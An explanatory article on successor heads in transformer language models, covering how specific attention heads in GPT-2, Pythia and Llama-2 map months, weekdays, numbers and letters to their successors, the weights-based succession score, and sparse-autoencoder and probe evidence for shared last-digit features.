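# Successor heads: how language models step through numbers, months, days and letters

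## Ordered sequences and how a transformer processes them

Successor heads are small components of large language models that turn an element of an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "7" into "8". A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. Almost all large ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers, each containing several attention heads. When Pythia-1.4B, an open model with about 1.4 billion parameters (numerical weights set by training), is given the words "If this is January, the next is", it continues with "February". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) traced much of this step to a single attention head in the model's thirteenth layer. The same head ranked first among all the model's heads on each of 64 prompts built from numbered lists.

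A language model can learn to recite the months because they appear in order throughout its training text, but it could do so in different ways. It could store each sequence separately, with some weights for the twelve steps between months and others for the seven steps between weekdays, and have no general idea of "next". A single head that handles months, weekdays and numbers suggests that the model represents "March", "3" and "Wednesday" partly through something they share, the third place in an order. Nobody programs this into a transformer, so it would have to emerge from training on next-word prediction alone. Most research on these heads examines whether it did and how far the sharing goes.

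Successor heads also mattered to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal signals, what computation it performs. Gould, Ong and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, outside toy models, the field had struggled to find components that people could understand and that recurred from model to model. They reported successor heads in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

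Here, an ordinal sequence is a set of tokens with a fixed order, such as numbers, months, weekdays or letters, and the successor of an element is the next one. Some of these sequences are cyclic, so Sunday leads to Monday and December to January. *Successor Heads* labels "first, second, third" as "cardinal words", but in ordinary grammar those are ordinals, and the cardinals are "one, two, three".

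### From tokens to scores

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A leading space usually counts as part of the token. In *Locating Cross-Task Sequence Continuation Circuits in Transformers*, Lan and Barez (2023) found that GPT-2 Small's tokenizer splits "eleven" into two tokens and "seventeen" into three unless a space comes before the word. A number split into several tokens has no single vector that a head could turn into its successor, so the studies mostly use elements that fit in one token.

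The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the later steps in the terms that most work on successor heads uses. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from this sum and adds its own result to it. Each result stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can separate it into each component's contribution.

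Each layer adds to the stream twice, once from its attention heads and once from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a feed-forward block that transforms the vector at one position without reading any other. Attention heads are the parts that carry information between positions. A head at the last word of a prompt can read from that word and from any earlier one, and it adds what it reads, in altered form, to the stream at the last word. If xⱼ stands for the vector at position j, the output of a head at position i is

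Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V · xⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j, and each position's shares add up to one. W_V compresses the vector into a much shorter one, often 64 or 128 numbers long, and W_O expands the result back to full length. Their product is the OV matrix (for "output" and "value"). A different pair of matrices, the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"), determines the attention shares.

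The study of successor heads relies on this separation. In the January prompt, the QK circuit determines whether the head at the final "is" attends to "January". If it does, the OV matrix alone determines what the head adds to the residual stream, and a successor head's addition favours "February". Researchers can therefore feed a token's vector to the OV matrix and see what the head would write, without running a sentence through the model. The argument is exact only in the simplest cases. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 Small reads vectors that nine earlier layers have changed. Choosing a good stand-in for those vectors takes judgement, and the usual choice is the output of MLP0, the first MLP in the model.

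After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference of their logits, so increasing that difference by one multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. This is why many experiments report a logit difference, such as the logit of "February" minus that of "January", instead of a probability.

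### Tools for studying a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and measuring how much worse the model's answer gets. The choice of replacement matters, and *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small* (Gould, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compares several on prompts like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which can give later layers inputs they never receive in normal use. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over related prompts, here sentences such as "If today is house, tomorrow is", which keeps the general context and removes only the day. The paper also averages over sentences like "If dog is tree, her is", a harsher test because it removes nearly all the context. Resampling ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen input, so the replacement stays within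 the range of outputs the component really produces.

Ablating a head can change the model's answer directly, indirectly or both. The head's direct effect is how its output changes the logits by passing through the residual stream straight to the unembedding, with every later component held fixed. The indirect effect comes through later heads and MLPs that use the head's output. The total effect includes both, and it can be smaller than the direct effect if later layers compensate for the loss.

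The logit lens applies the unembedding to the output of a layer or a single head partway through the model, showing which tokens that output makes more likely. It is quick and often informative, but it can miss information that is present. Gould, Ho and colleagues applied it to the vector that a successor head in GPT-2 Small reads at the position of the weekday. The weekday never appeared among the top ten tokens, although the head had to get its information from that vector. The model evidently stored the day in a form that the lens could not decode.

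A linear probe may succeed where the lens fails. It is a simple classifier, in the most basic case a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train on internal vectors to predict a property such as a token's place in its sequence. If the probe predicts well, a single matrix could extract the property from the vectors. The model may still not use the property, so careful studies also edit the vectors and check how the output changes.

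A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for something recognisable, and they don't have to choose in advance which properties to look for. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Two months later, Gould, Ong and colleagues applied it to number-like tokens and found what they call mod-10 features, which are directions shared by tokens whose position in their sequence ends in the same digit.

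### How the heads came to light

Papers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer. L12H0 means layer 12, head 0, and 9.1 means layer 9, head 1, which some papers write as (9, 1) or L9H1. Counting starts from zero, so 9.1 is the second head in the tenth layer. L12H0 is the Pythia-1.4B head from the January example, and 9.1 is its counterpart in GPT-2 Small.

In their April 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Gould, Ho and colleagues ran the seven weekday prompts through GPT-2 Small and applied the logit lens to each of its 144 heads. Only head 9.1 ranked the correct day above the other six on every prompt. Another head, 10.3, mainly copied the day already in the sentence, and the MLP in layer 9 appeared to undo some of that copying. On average, head 9.1 gave only about 21 per cent of its attention to the weekday and most of the rest to the marker at the start of the text. When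 the researchers forced all of the head's attention onto the weekday, the model's answers improved.

They then reduced the model to heads 9.1 and 10.3 and two MLPs, one of them MLP0, and fixed the attention of both heads on the day. This fragment answered all seven prompts correctly. It also gave the next month in eleven cases out of twelve, although months had not been used to construct it. The remaining answer, "Aug" after "July", was hardly an error. When prompted for the number after a given one, the complete GPT-2 Small did badly even up to ten, while a simple circuit around 9.1 got 83 of the first 100 numbers right. A fragment that outperforms the whole model is good evidence of what the head can do, but much weaker evidence of what it normally contributes, because the experimenters chose which token it read.

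With the attention fixed, a single matrix, the OV matrix of 9.1, described the head's whole operation. The post ended with the open questions of whether anyone could interpret that matrix and whether it might act like a rotation that carries each token to the next.

In *One is 1*, a July 2023 report from a hackathon run by the research organisation Apart Research, Mikhail L, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found the same head by a different method. They gave GPT-2 Small sequences such as "1 2 3 4" and corrupted versions such as "1 2 3 3". They then used activation patching, which, in a reversal of ablation, restores one component's output from the intact run and measures how much of the lost logit difference comes back. Restoring 9.1 recovered 0.21 of it for digits, 0.24 for months, 0.29 for weekdays and 0.30 for number words, and no other head exceeded 0.15 on any of these four. Letters fitted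 this pattern less well, with head 10.7 (0.73) marginally ahead of 9.1 (0.72) and six of the ten most important heads different from those for digits. However, the letter comparison rested on only seven prompts, because the model completes few letter sequences correctly.

L and colleagues also examined what 9.1 writes. Given a number, it often favoured the next number or a higher one, though sometimes a lower one, and they suggested that it might be a "next" head rather than just a copying head. They found that its OV circuit mattered much more than its QK circuit. They also noticed a head in GPT-2 Medium, 19.1, that seemed related to 9.1, but did not pursue it. They acknowledge weaknesses in the report, which was hackathon work, and say they would have left one of its ablation analyses out of a formal paper.

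In a November 2023 paper, Lan and Barez moved from single heads to circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out a task. The paper credits *One is 1* as an earlier project. They removed heads from GPT-2 Small one at a time, kept those whose removal hurt performance, and compared the resulting circuits for digits, number words and months. The three circuits shared components that detect members of a sequence and components that help predict the next member, including head 9.1. The exact list of heads varied with the replacement data and the wrong answer used for comparison, which is a reason to trust the heads that recurred more than the exact boundary of any one circuit. A later version of the paper calls 9.1 a successor head and describes the discovery as concurrent and independent.

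The name comes from *Successor Heads*, which Rhys Gould, Euan Ong, George Ogden and Arthur Conmy released in December 2023. They presented it that month at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and it became a poster at ICLR, another of the field's main conferences, in 2024. Gould had co-written the April post, and Conmy had supervised it. The paper extended the search beyond GPT-2 to the Pythia and Llama-2 models. It also replaced the loose description of a head that "increments" with a test on the weights, which defines a successor head as one that turns more than half of a fixed list of tokens into their successors.

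## Measuring succession from the weights

The test that defines a successor head needs no prompts. *Successor Heads* applies one head's OV matrix to the vector for a single token, such as "Tuesday", and checks whether the output favours "Wednesday" over the other weekdays. Repeating the check for every token on a fixed list gives the head a score between 0 and 1. The test takes little enough compute to run on every head in a model, and the scores can be compared across models of very different sizes.

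### The test tokens

The list, which the paper calls the succession dataset, draws on eight kinds of sequence: numerals, number words ("one", "two"), the words from "first" to "tenth", letters, weekdays, months, abbreviated weekdays ("Mon") and abbreviated months ("Jan"). Words appear both with and without a leading space, as separate tokens. The dataset has 1,041 tokens in total.

Only days and months wrap around. The other sequences stop at their last element. In the alphabet, for example, "Z" has no successor, so there are 25 steps to test.

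The variety makes the test hard to pass by memorization. A head that had stored only the seven steps between weekdays would succeed on a tiny fraction of the list. To score well, a head has to handle numerals, and its score rises further if it can also handle words, letters and abbreviations.

### From a token to a column of logits

The calculation starts from the OV circuit as Elhage and colleagues define it:

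W_U W_OV W_E

In the product W_U W_OV W_E, the embedding table W_E applies first, then the head's OV matrix W_OV, then the unembedding matrix W_U. W_E has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and the product is a square table with one row and one column for each token. The column for "Tuesday" lists what the head would add to the logit of every next token if it put all its attention on "Tuesday".

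For GPT-2 Small, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, the whole table would contain about 2.5 billion numbers, but a test on the seven weekdays needs only 49 of them. The head cannot hold an independent list of logits for each input token, because W_V reduces each input to 64 numbers and every column of the table is therefore a mixture of the same 64 columns.

This version of the circuit fits a head that reads raw embeddings. For heads in later layers, *Successor Heads* uses the effective OV circuit instead:

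W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)

MLP0(W_E) is the result of passing each token's embedding through the first MLP. MLP0 is nonlinear, so it can't be written as a matrix, but it still produces one vector per token. Everything after it is matrix multiplication, so the effective circuit gives a table that researchers can read in the same way as before.

The evidence for MLP0 is mainly experimental. Gould and colleagues switched off each MLP in GPT-2 Small in turn and found that losing MLP0 hurt next-day prediction by far the most. They also gave heads 9.1 and 10.3 only the output of layer 0, with that layer's attention heads switched off, and fixed both heads' attention on the weekday. The two heads then got five of the seven days right. One error was "Tuesday" without its leading space. The other came on "Sunday", where the logit of the day already in the prompt was too high.

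McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) also used MLP0's output, which they call the "effective embedding", in *Copy Suppression*, a study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. That head narrowly outranked 9.1 on letter sequences in *One is 1*. Ameisen and Batson (2024), writing in *Circuits Updates*, an informal collection of notes from the AI company Anthropic, saw the representation of ordinal tokens change sharply between the embedding and the output of the first MLP. They took their token vectors from the residual stream just after that MLP. This differs slightly from using the MLP's output alone, because the stream also contains the embedding. Their method gave sensible results even for heads in late layers.

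McDougall and colleagues state two conditions under which a column of this table describes what a head adds. The head must attend to a single source token, and the vector at that token's position must carry information about that token alone. They also ignore layer normalisation, which rescales vectors before they enter a component. Rescaling matters little for ranking tokens, since multiplying a whole column by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged, but it matters for measuring how much the head changes the final prediction.

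### Scoring a head

A head passes on the token "Tuesday" if, among the seven weekday entries in the "Tuesday" column of its effective OV circuit, "Wednesday" has the largest logit. The successor score is the share of tokens on which the head passes, and a head with a score above one half counts as a successor head.

The logits in this table are invented to show how the test works. They do not come from any model.

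| Output token | Logit after "Tuesday" (invented) | Logit after "Sunday" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| Tuesday | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Wednesday | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| Thursday | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Friday | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Saturday | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Sunday | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Result | pass | fail |

The head passes on "Tuesday" because the highest value in the column, 3.1, belongs to "Wednesday". It fails on "Sunday" because the highest value there belongs to "Sunday" itself. "Monday" comes second, but the score counts only the highest value.

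Suppose the same imaginary head passes on six of the seven weekdays, nine of the twelve months and 11 of the 25 letters that have a successor. It passes on 26 of 44 tokens, a score of 0.59, so it qualifies as a successor head even though it gets most letters wrong. Pooling the tokens gives long sequences more weight than short ones. In the real dataset, a head could fail on every weekday and still score above one half, because weekdays make up only a few of the 1,041 tokens.

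The score depends only on which token has the highest logit, not on how large its lead is. In the example, "Wednesday" beats "Thursday" by 1.1, but a lead of 0.01 would also have passed. Dividing all of the head's logits by a thousand would leave its score unchanged too, although the head would then have almost no influence on the model's predictions.

### What the scores show

*Successor Heads* reports that L12H0, one of 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B, scores eight times as high as the next best head. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the runner-up scores at most 0.125. Lowering the threshold from one half to any value above 0.125 would therefore still pick out only L12H0.

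The cut-off matters more in an 18-layer model on which Ameisen and Batson repeated the procedure, using a similar list of tokens that also included Roman numerals. Their top head mapped about 80 per cent of the tokens to their successors, and their second about 60 per cent. With a cut-off of 0.7 instead of 0.5, that model would have one successor head instead of two. The choice of 0.5 is a convention with no mathematical basis, though it is far above the success rate of guessing, which is one in seven for weekdays and one in 26 for letters.

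Ameisen and Batson's test was also harder because it compared each successor with every other ordinal token on the list, whereas *Successor Heads* compares it only with members of its own sequence. Given "1", the head had to rank "2" above "two", "second" and "February" as well as "3" and "4", and these tokens came closest behind the successor. The second head's errors were mostly tokens of a similar category, such as a month in place of a day or a number word in place of a numeral. Part of the gap between 60 and 80 per cent may therefore reflect confusion about which sequence a token belongs to rather than a failure to step forward. A test within single sequences would not detect that confusion. They present these results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

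They then dropped the threshold. For each head they flattened the table of ordinal inputs and outputs into one row, stacked the rows of all the heads, and applied independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into a small number of underlying patterns. One pattern was succession, with some crossover between related lists, so that "1" led to "2", "two" and "second". Another was copying, with "Monday" leading to "Monday" and "Mon". Each head's behaviour is a weighted sum of such patterns, and the heads with the highest scores on the simple tally also had the largest weights on the succession pattern. In this description, heads perform succession to different degrees, and successor heads are those that do it most.

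*Successor Heads* plots each model's scores for the separate kinds of sequence but doesn't print the values, so they are harder to state exactly. The earlier search in GPT-2 Small, which decoded the heads' outputs on real prompts instead of using the weights test, gives some idea of how uneven performance is. Gould and colleagues looked for heads that ranked the correct month above the other eleven on all twelve month prompts and found none. When they allowed one mistake, they found only head 9.1. Its top tokens were also less reliable for months than for days, and they included the correct month only inconsistently. With numbers, its outputs were very confident and included no irrelevant tokens.

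The December 2023 preprint describes the dataset, the score and the eightfold gap. The abstract of the version accepted at ICLR 2024 describes successor heads in the same terms and gives the same range of models. It also states that the heads are important for predicting ordinary text that involves succession, which analyzing the weights alone could not establish.

### A preference for later elements

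The score records only which logit in a column is highest, but the other logits are informative too. *Successor Heads* prints the full table of inputs and outputs for the words from "first" to "tenth". Besides favouring the successor, the head tends to give later words higher logits than earlier ones, which the paper calls a greater-than bias. When it attends to "fifth", for instance, it would tend to give "eighth" a higher logit than "second", although neither is the next word.

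Ameisen and Batson saw much the same pattern in their 18-layer model, where tokens earlier in the list than the input almost always received negative logits. The pattern also agrees with what *One is 1* reported about head 9.1 on numbers. Three groups using different models or methods therefore found that the heads favor later items over earlier ones in general, as well as favoring the next item.

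This complicates the idea that the head adds one. Part of a head's success could come from a general bias towards later elements combined with a preference for near ones, since the successor is the nearest later element. The bias towards later elements would work against the right answer at the end of a cyclic sequence. For example, "Monday" follows "Sunday" but is usually listed before it. The error on "Sunday" in GPT-2 Small fits this explanation, but a single error is weak evidence, and the copying head 10.3, which was part of the same fragment, may have caused it.

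### Is the head doing the work?

The effective OV circuit combines MLP0, the OV matrix and the unembedding, and passing the test does not by itself show which of them performs the step. MLP0 is nonlinear and could in principle have turned "Tuesday" into something like "Wednesday" before it reached the head, in which case the OV matrix would only be copying. The unembedding could also contribute if it happened to favour a token's successor for reasons unrelated to the head.

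*Successor Heads* tests this by leaving out the head and decoding the token representations directly with a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained adjustment that makes intermediate vectors easier to decode into predictions. This predicted the successor less than 1 per cent of the time. MLP0 has therefore not already written the next token in a form that the lens can decode, but the test does not show how much MLP0 prepares the representations for the head. For example, MLP0 may arrange ordinal tokens so that one matrix can move all of them forward at once, in which case the head's simple operation would depend on that earlier work.

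### What the score leaves out

The test compares logits only within a single sequence, so a head can pass for "Tuesday" even if it gives "the" a higher logit than "Wednesday". This happens in a mild form in GPT-2 Small. The tokens that head 9.1 favours most on the weekday prompts include some unrelated to days, and sometimes the correct day without its leading space. Gould and colleagues concluded that the head needs other components to filter out the irrelevant tokens. The score measures whether a head gets the order of a sequence right, but a correct answer also requires the model to favour the right kind of token.

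The successor score also leaves out the head's attention, which depends on context. Gould and colleagues showed this by changing how strongly GPT-2 Small was already predicting "tomorrow" at the end of the prompt. They added multiples of the unembedding vector for "tomorrow" to the residual stream just before head 9.1's layer. The head's attention to the weekday, normally 21 per cent, fell to 15 per cent when they subtracted the vector once and to 3 per cent when they subtracted it five times. It rose to 59 per cent when they added the vector five times. The OV matrix, and therefore the successor score, was the same in every run.

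Some later work treats attention as part of the definition. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, credits the 2023 paper with the view that successor heads attend strongly to the current token and then increment it, but the 2023 definition contains no condition on attention. Xu searched for successor heads in three open models with about a billion active parameters each (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B) by ranking heads on how much the last position in a sequence attends to itself. In Pythia, the top candidate gave 91 per cent of its attention to the previous token and only 7 per cent to its own position. In OLMo, all five candidates were in the first layer. Removing them reduced accuracy by about 81 percentage points, but removing five other first-layer heads at random reduced it by 57 points on average, so much of the drop did not depend on which heads were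 chosen. These results show that an attention pattern is a poor way to find the heads that matter for succession. They are little evidence of whether the three models contain heads that would pass the test on the weights, because Xu did not run it.

The effective OV circuit gives each token one fixed vector regardless of context, but words such as "second", "May" and "March" have several meanings, and by the tenth layer the model has usually used the surrounding text to distinguish them. The vector a head reads from "second" in "wait a second" presumably differs from the one it reads in "first, second", and the successor score does not measure either case specifically. Using one fixed vector seems safe for plain weekday prompts. When Gould and colleagues replaced the outputs of nearly all other components in GPT-2 Small with averages from unrelated sentences, the tokens that head 9.1 promoted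 hardly changed.

McDougall and colleagues tested whether the weights of head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small predict its behaviour on real text. The head lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, which makes it close to the opposite of a copying head. In its effective OV circuit, 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary had their own logit among the ten that the head reduced most. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2 per cent of the time, so the weights predicted the head's behaviour well but not perfectly. The researchers' attempt to predict the head's attention from its weights was less faithful to what it does in practice, which suggests that the OV half of a head is easier to study this way.

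Ameisen and Batson made a similar check for succession. They noted that a head with a high score might never attend to ordinal tokens, might have an output too small to matter, or might have effects through later layers that outweigh its direct effect and do something else. They then ran the model on full sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and mean-ablated each head in turn. The three heads with the highest scores ranked first, third and fifth by how much the successor's logit fell, so these are heads that the model uses. Attribution, a faster way to estimate each head's contribution, agreed on the top head but otherwise matched the other rankings poorly.

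The heads ranked second and fourth had low succession scores and were in layers 3 and 5, well before the successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13. Ameisen and Batson suggest that they may direct the attention of the later heads or influence later MLPs. If so, they help the model continue a sequence without themselves moving from one item to the next, and they could not be identified by any threshold on the successor score.

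## Features for the last digit in the head's input

The weights test cannot show whether a head uses one shared representation of position for months, weekdays and numerals or separate ones. Finding out requires looking inside the vectors that the head reads. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues did this for Pythia-1.4B by using a sparse autoencoder to split up the MLP0 outputs that stand for tokens in the effective OV circuit, each a list of 2,048 numbers. Ten of the resulting parts tracked the last digit of a token's position, whether the token was a numeral, a number word or a month.

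### Splitting a token's vector into parts

The autoencoder converts a vector x into a list z of activations, one for each feature, and then rebuilds x from the list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, which the feature's activation scales, and b_dec is a constant vector. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

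‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activation, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features for each token. The weight λ balances the two, and the researchers set it to 0.3.

The autoencoder trained for 100 epochs on vectors from the numbers 0 to 500 and from elements of other ordinal sequences. It had 512 features, so it could have given almost every number its own. The training objective has no term for last digits or succession, and the training didn't involve the head. If many tokens share a feature, the cause is either how MLP0 arranges its outputs or some quirk of the method.

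### Ten shared directions

The researchers used ablation to find which features the head relies on. For each token, they removed one feature at a time from the vector, passed the rest through L12H0, and measured how much the head's prediction of the successor worsened. The feature whose removal worsened the prediction most is the token's "most important feature".

Everything after MLP0 in the effective circuit is matrix multiplication, so the harm has a simple form. Suppose feature k has activation zₖ and direction dₖ, and u is the row of the unembedding matrix for the successor. Removing the feature lowers the successor's logit by

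zₖ · (u W_OV dₖ)

A feature matters for a token if it is strongly active on that token and its direction alone makes the head favour the token's successor.

Tokens whose positions end in the same digit tended to have the same most important feature. For example, 2, 32, "twelve" and "February" (the second month) belong to one class. The paper labels the ten features f0 to f9 and calls them mod-10 features, because the last digit of a number is its remainder after division by ten.

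The features match last digits only loosely. On average, 58.5 per cent of the tokens in a class had the same most important feature. If every number had its own feature, the figure would be 2 per cent for a class of 50, so there is a lot of sharing. But 58.5 per cent is too low to support the idea that the model has exactly one feature for each digit. The figure could also understate the sharing, since it counts only the top-ranked feature. For example, the feature for a last digit of 2 might be active for 32 but rank second.

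The researchers then fed each feature's direction to the head as if it were a token's vector. Given fᵢ, the head raised the logits of tokens ending in i + 1, so f₂ favours 3, 13 and 23. This result is not fully independent of the ablation, because the formula above implies that whichever feature matters most to 32 has to favour 33. The informative part is that a single direction favours the successors of 2, 12, 22 and the rest of the class, which the formula does not require.

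The last digit alone cannot produce the right answer. Since f2 is common to 2, 32 and "February", the rest of the vector has to determine whether the head favours 3, 33 or "March". October is the tenth month, so it belongs with f0, which favours places ending in 1, including both January and November. The head's greater-than bias could make it favour November. December belongs with f2, which favours March among the months. The correct answer, January, has to come from another part of the vector or from another component.

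### What the autoencoder contributes

Numbers dominated the training set. A direction that helps to rebuild a tenth of the 501 numbers reduces the total error far more than one that helps with the seven weekdays, so training strongly favoured features for structure in numerals and gave little weight to features specific to days or months. The September 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, which included the note by Ameisen and Batson, also describes an experiment by Trenton Bricken and three colleagues on how training data shapes features. Their largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, had 34 million features but few specific to biological weapons. The most relevant features concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. After they added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data, the most useful feature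 for recognising harmful biology prompts was about modifying pathogens.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the random weights that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data and changed only the random seed that sets those weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for a feed-forward block of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features had a close counterpart in a second autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's vectors, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

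The set-up in the 2023 study is less prone to this problem. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds when dictionaries were small and when the autoencoder combined ReLU with a penalty on total activation, as this one did. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared types of autoencoder on GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. They counted a feature as stable if a close match appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and as unstable if one appeared in at most 5 per cent. For the ReLU type, 76 to 81 per cent of features were stable and fewer than 1 per cent were unstable. For TopK, a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, 52 per cent were stable and 10 per cent unstable at similar sparsity. The more stable ReLU autoencoders rebuilt the vectors less accurately. Gould, Ong and colleagues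 also averaged over 100 training runs, so the ten classes are unlikely to be a chance result of one run.

Even a feature that reappears in every run may owe its shape to the method. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how autoencoders capture quantities that a model represents along a curve. The autoencoders they trained on Llama-3.1-8B spread each curve over many features, most of which were active on only part of it, although in theory a small, fixed group of features could together span the whole curve. For weekdays, how the features divided up the space differed between types of autoencoder.

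The same study offers some support for mod-10 features. Bhalla and colleagues examined how the model represents years, and most of their autoencoders had features for the ones digit, active once every ten years, as well as features for the decade. These autoencoders learned from 500 million tokens of varied text, so last-digit features can arise even when the training data isn't mostly numerals. But if last digits lie on a circle, as work on the geometry of numbers suggests, then f0 to f9 may each cover a section of that circle rather than represent ten separate things. The boundaries between sections could be arbitrary, but this matters less for whole numbers than for temperatures or colours, because no whole number falls between 2 and 3.

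Gerasimov and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with artificial data. They trained autoencoders on mixtures of 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 directions reappeared in almost every run. A feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders found roughly the same region each time. Individual features crowded into a few dimensions can therefore be poorly defined even when the space they occupy is real.

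Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise a more basic doubt about whether training an autoencoder discovers features. On artificial data with known features, three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. On a real model's activations, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. For causal editing, which tests whether changing a feature changes the output as expected, the random versions scored 0.73 against 0.72. Features that look meaningful are therefore weak evidence that training discovered anything. It would be useful to compare the 58.5 per cent with the result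 for a random dictionary too.

### A probe and single neurons

*Successor Heads* includes two checks that do not depend on the autoencoder. One is a linear probe trained to read the last digit of a token's position from the MLP0 output. A high score on the training tokens would have meant very little, because a linear classifier in 2,048 dimensions can fit any labelling of up to 2,049 affinely independent points, and the whole succession dataset has only 1,041 tokens.

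The probe gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 tokens from sequences it had not seen in training. Guessing would have got about ten right. If the model encoded position separately for each sequence, a probe trained on some sequences would do no better than guessing on the others. This makes the probe better evidence for a shared representation than the autoencoder, which was trained on the other sequences as well as the numbers.

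The researchers compared the probe's directions, one for each digit, with f0 to f9 and found a mean cosine similarity of about 0.71. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the two methods clearly found related directions, though far from identical. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, use 0.7 as the minimum for counting two features as the same, and the average here is only just above it. Some mismatch is expected because a probe's directions also adjust to whatever else varies in the vectors.

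A probe can only test for a property that the researcher has already named, so the autoencoder is useful for suggesting properties that nobody thought to look for. Once a property has a name, the probe usually works better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of the standard tests for autoencoders, cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that plain logistic regression, a simple kind of linear probe, beat probes built on autoencoder features. This held even with scarce data, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data.

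The other check was of individual neurons in MLP0. Some of them fired with a period of ten as the numbers increased, so they responded to numbers with the same last digit. The advantage of this evidence is that it comes directly from the model's own neurons, without relying on a trained tool.

However, a repeating pattern can arise without a usable representation of the last digit. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of language model, after training both on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 had a stronger period-10 signal than the transformer's, yet linear probes could not read the last digit from them better than chance. Even the raw frequency of each number in the training text has a period-10 pattern, so a periodic neuron could reflect how common different numbers are.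 The neurons therefore add to the case for mod-10 features mainly because the probe succeeded too.

### Probes for other moduli

People write numerals in base ten, but weekdays and months have cycles of seven and twelve. The model could therefore have represented position with a different modulus or with several at once, so the researchers trained probes for every modulus from 2 to 25. The mod-7 probe, for example, predicts a position's remainder after division by seven. The mod-10 probe generalised best.

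The mod-7 probe identified none of the seven weekdays. Random guessing would get one right on average and none about a third of the time, so this is only weak evidence against a shared seven-step cycle. Still, the result gives no sign that the model treats "Wednesday" as the third step of a cycle that it also uses for numbers. The mod-12 probe identified 8 of the 12 months, where guessing would get one on average. Luck is unlikely to explain that many, so the evidence does not show that ten is the only modulus that carries information across sequences.

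Fu and colleagues got a similar ranking for numbers alone, in a transformer of 300 million parameters that they trained themselves. They scored probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect classification:

| Modulus | Kappa for the number's remainder |
|---|---|
| 2 | 96.1 |
| 10 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 34.9 |
| 3, 7 and 9 | near chance |

The last digit of a number determines its remainder after division by two and by five, so the top three rows largely describe one finding. The eight months are puzzling because a number's remainder after division by twelve depends on its remainders after division by three and four, and Fu and colleagues found almost no signal for three. Perhaps the probe can place "March" because it resembles the numeral 3, even if the numbers have no cycle of twelve. The comparison is imperfect because Fu and colleagues probed embeddings from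 a different model, and MLP0 may add information that the embeddings lack.

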